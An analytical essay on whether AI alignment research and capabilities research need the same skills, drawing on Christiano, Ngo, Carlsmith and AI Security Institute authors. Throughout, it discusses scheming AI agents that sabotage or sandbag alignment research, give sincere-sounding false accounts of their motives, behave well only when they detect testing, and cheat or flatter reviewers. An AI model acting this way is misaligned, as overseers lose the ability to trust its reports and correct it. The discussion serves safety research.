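# Whether alignment research and capabilities research differ in aim rather than skill

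## The claim and the distinctions it rests on

People who worry about where AI is heading often divide technical AI research into two kinds. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what people intend, and to show that they do. One position, the same-skills view, is that the two fields need the same skills and differ only in aim. If so, a good capabilities researcher could become a good alignment researcher by changing her aim and learning some background.

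Among humans, the view matters mostly for careers and grants, but it matters more widely once AI systems do research themselves. A laboratory with an AI system that does AI research well may still not have an automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a good human researcher (the goal OpenAI announced in 2023). If it does not, the system may lack either an ability or an aim. Better training and more examples of good work are the remedy for a missing ability. If the aim is missing, the laboratory needs to find out what the system is trying to do, and extra research skill would not help with that and might make things worse.

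### The two kinds of research, and AI systems that do them

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes capabilities research as work to make AI systems "generally better at any sort of task". For example, one team might find a way to run a chatbot on half the computing power without making its answers worse. Another might improve reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding a model for good outputs and penalising bad ones, so that the model learns to write working programs sooner.

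Alignment research can be just as concrete. One team might look for a way to train out sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user already believes. Another might try to provoke a model into misconduct, to learn whether its good behaviour holds up under pressure. Anthropic calls the first kind of work "alignment capabilities" and the second "alignment science", and compares them to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that attacks them.

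Some projects serve both fields, and much research belongs to neither. Richard Ngo points out in *Defining alignment research* that most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow area and so counts as neither alignment nor capabilities.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for instance by running programs or searching the web, with little human oversight. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that do research. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce one fault at a time, such as sycophancy, in a small language model. Each agent reads a survey of the literature, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on the top one before it has any results. Another AI system checks the code for cheating. The agent then trains the small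 model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores the outcome. The agent posts the score where the other agents can see it and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

Very little in that loop is specific to alignment. If we replaced the sycophancy tests with mathematics problems, the same agents could go through the same steps and be doing capabilities research. The essay *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* argues more generally that many tasks in alignment research are plausibly ordinary software and machine learning engineering, such as debugging large code bases, using computing power and finding good training data. I suspect this overlap explains much of the appeal of the same-skills view.

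However, the loop did not include choosing the faults and the tests, which Chen and colleagues did themselves. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this is the normal division of labour in the early stages of automation. Agents run fairly open-ended tasks, while humans set the targets and do most of the important fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which competent judges may disagree. Such tasks include judging whether a result will hold outside the experiment, or whether a model has really improved rather than just learned to do well on the test. In the experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents helped to create benchmarks, but humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. So "does AI research well" may describe a system that runs the loop, or one that could also decide what the loop should be for.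 The same-skills view is close to obvious for the loop, but much less obvious for the judgements around it.

### Being able and trying

The usual statement of the difference between ability and aim in an AI system comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He also uses the narrower name intent alignment, as in his interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). His model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest but may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. An assistant who buys apples for an H who prefers oranges is still aligned, because they were trying to do what H wants. Knowing more, even about H's tastes, would make the assistant better but not more aligned in Christiano's sense.

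One mistake on his list is that an aligned assistant may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. An AI system could therefore be trying to help its laboratory and still be a poor alignment researcher. The definition also allows the reverse, a system that is very good at aligning other systems but is itself pursuing other goals.

A research project and the system carrying it out can have different aims. Ngo holds that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, and that extending the words to kinds of research causes problems. Both uses apply when the researcher is an AI system. A laboratory may assign an alignment project to a system that is pursuing a high score or the approval of whoever reads the report. The project is then alignment research by its aim, even though the system does not share that aim. The claim that an able system only has to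 try is about the system's aim, not the project's.

"Trying" is a loose word. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise and finds it unclear how to apply terms like "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers trained it on, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not try to maximise it. For research, a rough working definition of trying is enough. A system tries when it uses its ability for the purpose the laboratory gave it, including in work that nobody will check.

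"Able" is not much more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a system may have an ability that it does not show until someone asks in the right way, supplies the right tools or gives it some further training. Getting a system to show such an ability is called elicitation. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith uses elicitation to separate two ways in which a laboratory could end up without good automated alignment research. Its AI systems might be incapable of research at the level of top human experts, or they might be capable of it and the laboratory might fail to elicit it safely.

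Elicitation can fail for innocent reasons. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Elicitation can also fail because the system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming system might sabotage the research it hands over, or it might withhold its best work, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues define sandbagging as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, "potentially" to avoid scrutiny or restrictions, which leaves the motive open. The narrower sense of deliberately performing below one's ability is more useful here, because without intent sandbagging can't be distinguished from poor elicitation.

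A sharp line between having an ability and lacking it is hard to draw. Carlsmith observes that the innocent ways of failing to elicit an ability overlap heavily with the ways of failing to create it. If a system would do good alignment research after a week of further training on expert examples, it is unclear whether it had the ability beforehand. The more training we count as elicitation, the more systems count as able, and the easier it is for the same-skills view to be true. A dispute about the view can therefore turn out to be a dispute about how much training counts as elicitation.

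### Three claims in one

The same-skills view, as people apply it to AI systems, bundles together three claims that one can accept or reject separately.

**Definition claim:** What makes a piece of research alignment research, as opposed to capabilities research, is its aim.

**Skill claim:** Alignment research and capabilities research need the same skills.

The automated alignment researcher is therefore a motivational milestone in AI development rather than a capability milestone. We recognise it by what an already capable system tries to do, rather than by what the system can do.

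The definition claim is a proposal about how to use words, so no experiment could refute it. One can only object that it sorts research badly, as Ngo does when a commenter under *Defining alignment research* proposes nearly this definition. The definition also doesn't settle whether alignment and capabilities research take different skills. If we defined medical research as research that aims to cure disease, we would still have to find out whether curing heart disease and curing depression take the same skills. Someone who sorts research by its methods or effects instead might still find that the same people do well at both kinds.

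The skill claim is factual and may well be partly true. The two fields could share the skills of writing code and running experiments, but differ in the judgement needed to decide which experiment would show anything. The skill claim is also easy to confuse with a claim about how well the work can be checked. In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate because people can ultimately evaluate it by objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment research has to rely on possibly faulty human judgement. Carlsmith broadly agrees that this is very possible, but insists that he calls some research "conceptual" because of the tools available for evaluating it, not the cognitive skills it requires. Similarly, two exam questions can require the same skill even if only one has an answer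 key. However, developers train AI systems on whatever they can check, so a difference in checking could, over time, produce a difference in what the systems can do.

The milestone claim depends mainly on its "therefore". The conclusion does not follow from the definition claim, and it follows from the skill claim only if the system already has all the shared skills. The phrase "can do AI research in general" is ambiguous on this point. If it includes alignment research, the conclusion is trivial. If it means only that the system does well at the capabilities tasks on which a laboratory has tested it, the conclusion requires the skill claim to hold for fuzzy judgements as well as coding.

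Carlsmith expects that AI systems capable of causing a loss of human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. He adds that such systems would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for themselves. This supports something like the milestone claim, but it rests on how much general ability those systems would have, not on the two fields using the same skills. Someone can therefore reject the skill claim and still think that, by the time it matters most, AI systems will be able to do alignment research and the doubt will be about their aims. Innocent failures of elicitation fit awkwardly into either version of the claim. A system with plenty of latent ability and no hidden objective may still produce mediocre research because nobody has shown it what good research looks like, which is not a problem of motivation in the usual sense.

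### What the cases look like from outside

Crossing ability with trying gives four cases. The table describes what a laboratory would probably see in each after assigning an alignment project.

| | Trying to do the research | Not trying to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Good research arrives, and it holds up even in the parts that nobody was expected to check. | The research is weak, or it looks good and has flaws where nobody is likely to look. |
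| **Unable** | The research is weak, and its errors fall wherever the problem is hard. | The research is weak, and neither clearer instructions nor stronger incentives improve it much. |

An able system that holds back and a willing system that lacks the skill can look alike, since both produce weak research. Asking the system about its efforts does not resolve this, because a schemer can write a sincere-sounding account. Ngo writes that we cannot deduce internal motivations from external behaviour, and he regards this as the core of the alignment problem. A laboratory that mistakes sandbagging for inability will train the system further and get a more able schemer. The opposite mistake will lead it to look for a hidden objective that does not exist.

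Skilled sabotage can also pass for success. This is most likely on fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

An obvious way to tell whether an AI system is unwilling or unable to do good alignment research is to look at its other work. Suppose it does excellent capabilities research and poor alignment research. If both fields require the same skills, the gap is suspicious, because either the laboratory has elicited those skills badly for alignment research or the system is not trying. If they require different skills, the system may just find alignment research harder, and the gap gives no particular reason to suspect its motives.

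## Whether the researcher's aim is what makes research alignment research

The clearest statement that aim defines alignment research is a comment on *Defining alignment research*, which Richard Ngo posted on 19 August 2024. The commenter counts research as alignment research when its goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned", and as capabilities research when its goals are primarily about making AIs more capable, whatever its method, topic or results. By this definition, two people who study the same chatbot transcripts are doing different kinds of research if one wants to learn when the model deceives its users and the other wants to learn how it could finish more tasks.

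The commenter draws the line there for a practical reason. Many people wake up every day wondering how to design a training run that will produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The commenter wants them to wake up wondering instead whether AGI would be aligned if their colleagues built it and applied the standard alignment techniques, and how they could improve the odds. An aim in this sense is the question that guides someone's daily work, which is easier to identify than a private feeling.

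The definition is only as clear as the word "aligned", though. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) writes that when machine learning researchers thought about alignment, they mostly thought about making a model's behaviour match its training objective. He recalls that the mainstream field expected developers to specify goals through reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour. Even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language fitted badly into that picture. Two researchers could both sincerely say they want aligned AI, and only one of them might be working on intent alignment in Christiano's sense.

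### Sorting research by its effects

Ngo finds it tempting to classify research by how people can use it rather than by what researchers want, but he thinks this fails, mainly because people can so often use the same result to make AI systems both more aligned and more capable. Under this approach, research would count as alignment research to the extent that people can use it to improve alignment, and as capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to improve capabilities.

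Ngo's first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. This makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out a task coherently. Scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, can catch misbehaviour. Ngo expects it to become important for producing training data too, and cites a paper in which language models acting as critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated as flawless. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, lets researchers inspect a model's reasoning and also draw more capable behaviour out of the model by adjusting its internal signals as it runs.

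Even very abstract alignment research may also advance capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the mathematical theory of agents, thought its theory might do this and kept it secret partly for that reason. The effects of good research are hard to foresee. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful.

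Even if researchers could foresee the effects of their work, they would disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI is likely to go wrong. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Christiano, on the other hand, has defended research on RLHF and on language model agents. Ngo calls the large body of work that is neither alignment nor capabilities research "applications research". He thinks some published comparisons of the number of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading because they leave it out.

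These are good reasons not to sort every project by its effects, but some work is easy to sort that way. In a forum discussion, *Alignment and capabilities*, one participant lists faster and cheaper chips and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, as capabilities progress that is not alignment progress. The same participant notes that if capabilities research means anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company, then alignment research is by definition a very small subset of it. Sorting by effects is therefore hard mainly for alignment research, because an AI that does what its users intend is nearly always more useful to them, while much capabilities work has no particular bearing on alignment.

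Defining alignment research by the researcher's aim avoids the forecasting problem, because she can know her aim without knowing where her results will end up. The commenter argues that a researcher can judge her own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of her work.

### Ngo's two properties

Ngo looks at the research itself rather than the researcher's aims, and he proposes two features that make it valuable for preventing misalignment.

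**Worst-case focus:** Most machine learning research tries to improve a model's average performance. Alignment researchers care mainly about the worst things a model might do, which may be very rare and may happen mostly when the model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to cybersecurity. In an ideal world most software engineering would count as security work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, highly secure systems typically don't appear unless security is some team's main priority. (This comparison seems to help the commenter, since it implies that the work gets done only when somebody makes it their aim.)

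One property Ngo considers is a scientific approach. Engineers mainly want to make things work, whereas scientists want to understand how they work. Ngo favours science because he thinks people do not yet understand neural networks well enough to align very capable ones. But he expects most scientific work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, to yield little except better optimisers, so he narrows the property to research on a model's cognition rather than its behaviour. He takes this contrast from psychology, where mid-twentieth-century behaviourists held that nobody could study inner mental states scientifically, and later researchers studied them anyway.

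The two properties together form a three-by-three table. Ngo uses "pessimistic-case" for the step between average-case and worst-case. The entries are his central examples, each with a short explanation.

| | Average-case | Pessimistic-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failure) |
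| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science (studying how training works) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability (finding where a network represents human concepts) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a network) | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents) |

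Ngo defines alignment research as research close to the bottom-right corner of his grid and capabilities research as research close to the top-left, with a spectrum between them. He admits that exactly where he places each subfield is subjective. For instance, he puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row, even though researchers have studied it rigorously, because the best defences still seem to him fairly unprincipled.

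The commenter objected that the spectrum leads to bad advice. In the commenter's view, it is very important that many capabilities researchers move to alignment, but not particularly important that anyone moves from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and that move might even do harm. Ngo agreed, and said he would add that a researcher should also weigh how feasible a direction is. He pointed out that the aim-based definition could encourage the same move. Someone who hates the idea of making AI more capable might leave scalable oversight for agent foundations because scalable oversight is more likely to help capabilities.

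A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* accepted the general approach but wanted different properties. Research on a network's internals can still be superficial if it shows only that changing some parameter raises performance, so the reviewer would ask whether the research explains a mechanism. The reviewer would also replace the distinction between average and worst cases with one between fragile methods, which work if developers can tolerate failures and fix each one, and robust methods, which developers need if they cannot tolerate even one. The reviewer also wanted research to be precise, and to cover human beings as well as AI systems, because people are confused about their own preferences. Defining alignment research by its properties therefore leaves plenty of room for dispute too, but outsiders can at least examine those properties.

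The two definitions can classify ordinary laboratory work differently. Chen and colleagues set agents to reduce sycophancy in a small model, which is an alignment problem if judged by the project's goal. The same work would probably go in the engineering row of Ngo's table, some way from the alignment corner.

### Three difficult cases

In the discussion under his post, Ngo first tested the aim-based definition on researchers who simply want to understand how neural networks work. Alignment researchers tend to assume that such work helps alignment more than capabilities, but many people who do interpretability don't have that as a goal. The commenter accepted that research done purely out of curiosity is basic science, neither alignment nor capabilities research, but would still prefer these people to switch. For example, they might study networks in order to predict how an AGI trained with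 RLHF would behave if it had a real opportunity to take over. This answer is consistent, but it excludes much interpretability work from alignment research.

Ngo's next case is a researcher who designs a training run to produce a frontier model so that people can study it and advance alignment. This is alignment research by aim, but Ngo's table puts scaling in the capabilities corner whatever anyone hopes to learn from it. He finds the motive odd, but he would bet that a chunk of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. The post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* describes the view that people need to understand how AGI works to do alignment research. Judged by aim, someone who held this view could spend a career making models stronger and count as an alignment researcher throughout.

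A defender of the aim-based definition might reply that a project's goal is whatever would count as its success. The training run succeeds if it yields a stronger model, so it is capabilities research, whatever the team plans to do next. But suppose a team trains a model to deceive people so that the team can test lie-detection methods on it. The training succeeds if the model deceives well, yet the project looks like alignment research because of what the team wants the model for. The definition needs a rule for how far along a chain of purposes to look, and the word "primarily" does not supply one.

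Ngo's third case is Chris Olah, who is known for his interpretability research. Ngo thinks Olah has done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Under the aim-based definition, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Ngo has talked to Olah and is confident that he cares about alignment, but cannot tell whether his motives are 90% curiosity and 10% alignment or the reverse. Ngo also doubts that the ratio is meaningful.

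Another commenter considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment and thought his motives basically explained why. When asked, the commenter denied having inferred the irrelevance from the motives and said the judgement came from a detailed view of what the alignment problem involves. So this commenter too had assessed the work before using its author's aims to explain its irrelevance. But the exchange also shows the weakness of Ngo's alternative, because two well-informed people read the same papers and disagreed about whether they matter for alignment at all.

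### Advice to researchers and decisions about grants

Ngo's larger worry is that if alignment research is whatever people with the right motives do, insiders will find it very easy to favour their own. Grants, workshop invitations, mentoring and career advice would go to people who use the expected phrases. Ngo thinks this would damage a research community and make it factional. He adds that breakthroughs have often come from people whom established scientists disliked, and that curiosity about a subject seems to be one of the best predictors of who makes them.

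The commenter replied that the definition was meant to encourage researchers more than to judge them. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should look at whether the proposed research seems useful for alignment, not at the proposer's intentions. This settles much of the dispute, but the people who allot money and jobs then need a way to recognise useful alignment research that does not depend on aims, and the aim-based definition does not provide one.

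The two sides still disagree on the factual question of whether caring about alignment makes someone better at it. Ngo would much rather an interpretability team hired a person fascinated by neural networks than one who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. One commenter favours the opposite choice, citing Sam Marks. The commenter thinks Marks's work on making interpretability techniques useful gets a lot of leverage because he is trying to be useful.

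Some comparisons of the two fields don't require knowing researchers' motives. For example, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts how much automation will speed up each field by comparing five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research.

### When the researcher is an AI system

The commenter defended the use of motives partly by arguing that people usually just state them. We cannot safely assume that an AI system will do the same, because a schemer can sound sincere. Even a system with nothing to hide may describe its motives wrongly.

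Whether a paper counts as alignment research could depend on the laboratory's aim or on the aim of the AI system that wrote it, but the laboratory wouldn't know under either rule whether to rely on the paper. If the laboratory's aim decides, anything it assigns as alignment research counts, including a deliberately flawed paper. If the system's aim decides, a sound and useful paper that a scheming system wrote to win the laboratory's trust doesn't count, even though the laboratory could use every result in it.

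In making that decision, the laboratory is more like a grantmaker than a career adviser, so it should judge the work. That is enough when people can check the work thoroughly. On tasks that are hard to supervise, they can't, so the laboratory has to rely partly on the researcher. The researcher's aim is then evidence about the parts nobody checked, whatever we call the research. The aim probably matters more for alignment than for capabilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* repeats Carlsmith's warning that scheming AIs could undermine progress on alignment research specifically. A scheming AI has an obvious reason to spoil research that might expose it, and much less reason to spoil research that would make its successors stronger.

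Advice also affects people and AI agents differently. A person who takes the commenter's advice changes her aim. A laboratory can give an AI agent a new question in one line of instructions, and the agent may work on it diligently without changing its aim.

### Why the definition leaves the skills open

Accepting the aim-based definition would not establish that the two fields require the same skills, as the example of medical research showed. "The two fields differ only in aim" has two meanings. It can mean that we use only aim to tell the fields apart, which is a choice about words. It can also mean that once we sort research by aim, there is no other important difference. That is a claim about the world, and it is false if the goal of aligned AI leads researchers to problems that capabilities researchers can ignore and lack the skills to solve.

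We can tell alignment research from capabilities research by aim alone, but this does not show whether they also differ in skill. Prosecuting and defending differ in aim but require the same skills, including knowledge of criminal law and the ability to cross-examine a witness. In England the same barrister may prosecute one week and defend the next. A chemist who designs a new drug and a statistician who searches hospital records for its rare side effects differ in both aim and skill. The chemist wants a drug that works, while the statistician wants to know whether it harms people, and neither could take over the other's job next week.

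Ngo's definition is less neutral about skill. He sorts research partly by its methods, so under his definition the two fields already differ in method, which makes a difference in skill much easier to find. He also thinks that worst-case work, like security, calls for a different skillset. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the skills are the same because one is thinking of training a chatbot out of sycophancy and the other of agent foundations.

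## Theoretical arguments on whether the skills are the same

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects a plan to build an AI system that does AI research at least as well as human experts and then have it solve the alignment problem. The plan depends on the assumption that a system good at AI research can also do alignment research.

### The case for shared skills

We can put the case for shared skills as three premises and a conclusion.

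1. Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers experiment on the same models, write the same kinds of code and read the same literature.
2. Researchers in both fields need judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean, and it is the same judgement.
3. Someone with these abilities can turn them to a new question after learning some background.
4. Therefore, anyone who can do good capabilities research can do good alignment research, and her aim decides which she does.

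Few people dispute that alignment and capabilities research share tools. The agents that Chen and colleagues assigned to reduce sycophancy could have followed the same steps to improve a model's mathematics.

The premise about judgement is more contentious. In its favour, Carlsmith, who is not a capabilities researcher, has the impression that capabilities researchers have to form hypotheses, interpret data and prioritise experiments, which is much more than trying things until a score rises. He thinks a lot of alignment research is similar. One of his examples is the finding that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more generally. A team that finds something like this has to rule out mundane explanations and decide what to test next, as does a capabilities team when a model improves for no obvious reason.

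Aristotle writes in *Metaphysics* IX that medicine is a capacity for producing disease as well as health, and that the doctor's desire or choice decides which one results. Alignment and capabilities research could likewise differ only in aim if both drew on the same knowledge, but people dispute whether they do.

Carlsmith makes a separate argument that doesn't compare the two fields. He expects that AI systems able to take control from humans could also do expert-level alignment research. If he is right, then for at least some time before any loss of control, somebody would probably have a system that could do this research, which is why he concentrates on failures to elicit it. He counts a system as able to do a task if it would do it well with a different prompt, and generally also if a small amount of further training would bring out that performance.

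This argument is plausible, but it has a gap. Carlsmith says such systems would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for themselves, but that could happen long after they took control. An AI system might take control by hacking, by persuasion, or because people had already handed it most of the work, and only later learn how to align a successor. Even if Carlsmith is right, a laboratory might have an able system and still be in control for only a short time, and he accepts that it matters a lot how early the ability arrives.

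He also points out that AI systems are much better at tasks on which developers have spent a lot of effort, building the right tools and fixing problems in training. A laboratory that has done this for coding but not for alignment will probably get better capabilities research than alignment research from the same system. The gap may only reflect where the laboratory put its effort, though from outside it would look like a difference between the skills the two fields require.

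### A number that goes up, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith worries about alignment research in particular mainly because of how people judge it. He sorts research into three kinds of domain. In the first, people mainly check whether a number improved, such as a model's error when it predicts the next word of a text. In what he calls normal science, which includes physics and biology, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the rest of the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue about a claim, without getting to see the answer.

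Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science because experiments keep correcting their ideas and mathematics gives them formal ways to check an argument. He thinks their record with conceptual research is much weaker, and that disagreements there can last indefinitely. Alignment and capabilities research each include more than one kind of work. Placing capabilities work in the bottom row goes beyond Carlsmith, who doesn't discuss it.

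| | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| **A number that goes up** | Lowering a model's error in predicting text | Lowering the rate at which a model flatters users or cheats on tests |
| **Normal science** | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misaligned in general |
| **Conceptual research** | Choosing an overall plan for building AGI | Identifying new ways in which AI systems could go wrong, or judging a whole safety strategy |

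Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research in the first two rows. Researchers have far better access to a neural network than neuroscientists have to a brain, and can run experiments at the speed of a computer. Alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. He therefore expects this research to be about as hard to judge as physics or biology, and plausibly about as hard as some capabilities research.

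Carlsmith's worry is conceptual research, the bottom row. He defines it by how the work can be evaluated, not by the skill it takes, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because others could check it against observations and verify the mathematics. Carlsmith is also not sure that conceptual research will be harder to automate. In 2025 he found leading AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow physical experiments. So his three domains do not show that alignment research takes a special skill.

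Capabilities research has conceptual problems too. A laboratory deciding whether to spend a year's computing budget on one training run has to judge the plan before anyone can test it, which makes the judgement conceptual by Carlsmith's definition. But the run then succeeds or fails, and people learn whose judgement to trust next time. With predictions about how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would behave, there may be no such lesson, or it may come too late to be useful.

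How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work is needed. Carlsmith assumes that getting all the way to a safe superintelligence needs a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that humans can build an expert-level automated alignment researcher mostly through the kind of experiments they already run, just as they wouldn't need to make great advances in physics to build an AI that can do physics. If he is right, the claim that the skills are the same could be roughly true of the research that has to come first but false of some later research.

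### How agents that aren't scheming could mislead a laboratory

The most detailed argument on the other side is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute. They imagine a laboratory that starts with Agent 0, which isn't scheming. Agent 0 and the human staff study how to align a slightly stronger Agent 1, then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1 to work on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

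Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is wrong, even though no agent intended to deceive anyone. They set aside the cases where an agent sabotages the research or where nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the laboratory at least knows that it has failed.

One argument starts from the claim that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure the thing they want to improve, so they train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would misbehave when it could do serious harm, but they can't put it in that position to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, attempts to provoke misconduct, or experiments on weaker models. There is no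 clear standard for judging what a good result on a substitute implies about behaviour in the real situation.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that people are systematically bad at many of these judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without evidence for it. Later experiments exposed the mistake, which allowed physicists to correct it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have been less successful at correcting their mistakes. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a laboratory to deploy a misaligned AI before anybody finds the error, so they conclude that agents must make these judgements reliably the first time.

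Even if every individual paper is correct, a laboratory can still combine the evidence wrongly. Suppose it initially gives Agent 1 a 50% chance of scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the results mean nothing and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The average over both cases is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%), or about 5%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% that holds if the theory is right. Another hundred papers based on the same theory could not bring the average below 5%.

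Bowkis and colleagues list several sources of this kind of dependence. Papers can share a method, reviewers can share a bias, and agents can share weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and training data. Some dependencies are easy to see, but others appear only in a group of papers and not between any two of them. The laboratory could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

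All of this could happen to human researchers as well. The authors give five reasons to expect that errors in research by AI agents will be harder to spot:

1. Developers train agents to win the approval of human judges. On tasks that people judge badly, this removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that humans wouldn't. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals to the tested model what the test is for.
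3. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and the bigger the pile of evidence, the more hidden connections it can contain.
5. The solution for a superintelligence might rest on arguments that no human can follow.

These are reasons to distrust the plan, but most of them are not specific to alignment. Reviewers could also miss an agent's mistakes in capabilities research, and the authors' examples of cheating by current models come largely from coding. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because if cheating and flattery by agents also slow capabilities research, companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem, and the fix may help alignment too. In the argument, alignment differs because nobody can let the mistakes surface and then correct them.

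The fourth reason also counts against the common hope that AI labour could greatly speed up alignment research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, could do more research in months than the field has done so far. This is a strong argument if progress is limited by labour. It is weaker if progress is limited by knowing which results to believe, because 10,000 copies of one system would provide far fewer than 10,000 independent opinions.

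### Results that are unsafe to verify

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) argues that feedback is hard to get in alignment because researchers have to trade off how direct a test is against how safe it is. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while trying it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

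An AI system meant to make money can be tested at many steps between these extremes. A developer could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, and finally for raising a company's value by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but an irresponsible company could go as far as the final test and still get several rounds of feedback. Measurable results can also provide feedback on fuzzy tasks. It is hard to judge a research idea directly, but in capabilities research a good one eventually improves benchmark scores.

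The direct way to test alignment research would be to build a misaligned superintelligence and see what it does. Asking reviewers whether the research looks good is safe, but it rewards research for looking good. Griffin thinks there may be no reliable test in between, and regards this as a crux for whether automated alignment research can keep pace with capabilities.

Paul Christiano gives a reasonable reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn about it beforehand, for example by building toy versions of alignment failures and seeing which remedies work. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a man called Bob. Before ever handing Bob a butcher's knife, Carlsmith can be confident that Bob won't stab him, because he knows a lot about how Bob behaves.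 But Carlsmith agrees that the inference is much weaker if an AI system can tell when people are testing it and behaves well for that reason.

The lack of a direct test is therefore a matter of degree. If each generation of AI systems is only slightly stronger than the last, what researchers learn from one should mostly hold for the next, which gives them something close to direct feedback. They have much less if abilities jump. Griffin describes both the smoothness of progress and the value of today's experimental work as open disagreements, and neither concerns whether a capabilities researcher has the right skills.

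In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo claims that worst-case work, like computer security, needs its own skillset. A programmer mostly wants a program to work for its users, while a security engineer has to imagine an opponent looking for the one input that breaks it. Alignment researchers who want to rule out rare misbehaviour are in a similar position, and running the model on more ordinary questions doesn't help them much. They can search for bad behaviour by attacking the model, but Ngo notes that the search is only as good as the attacker. Proving that a model is safe would require a precise definition of "safe", which he thinks will take significant breakthroughs.

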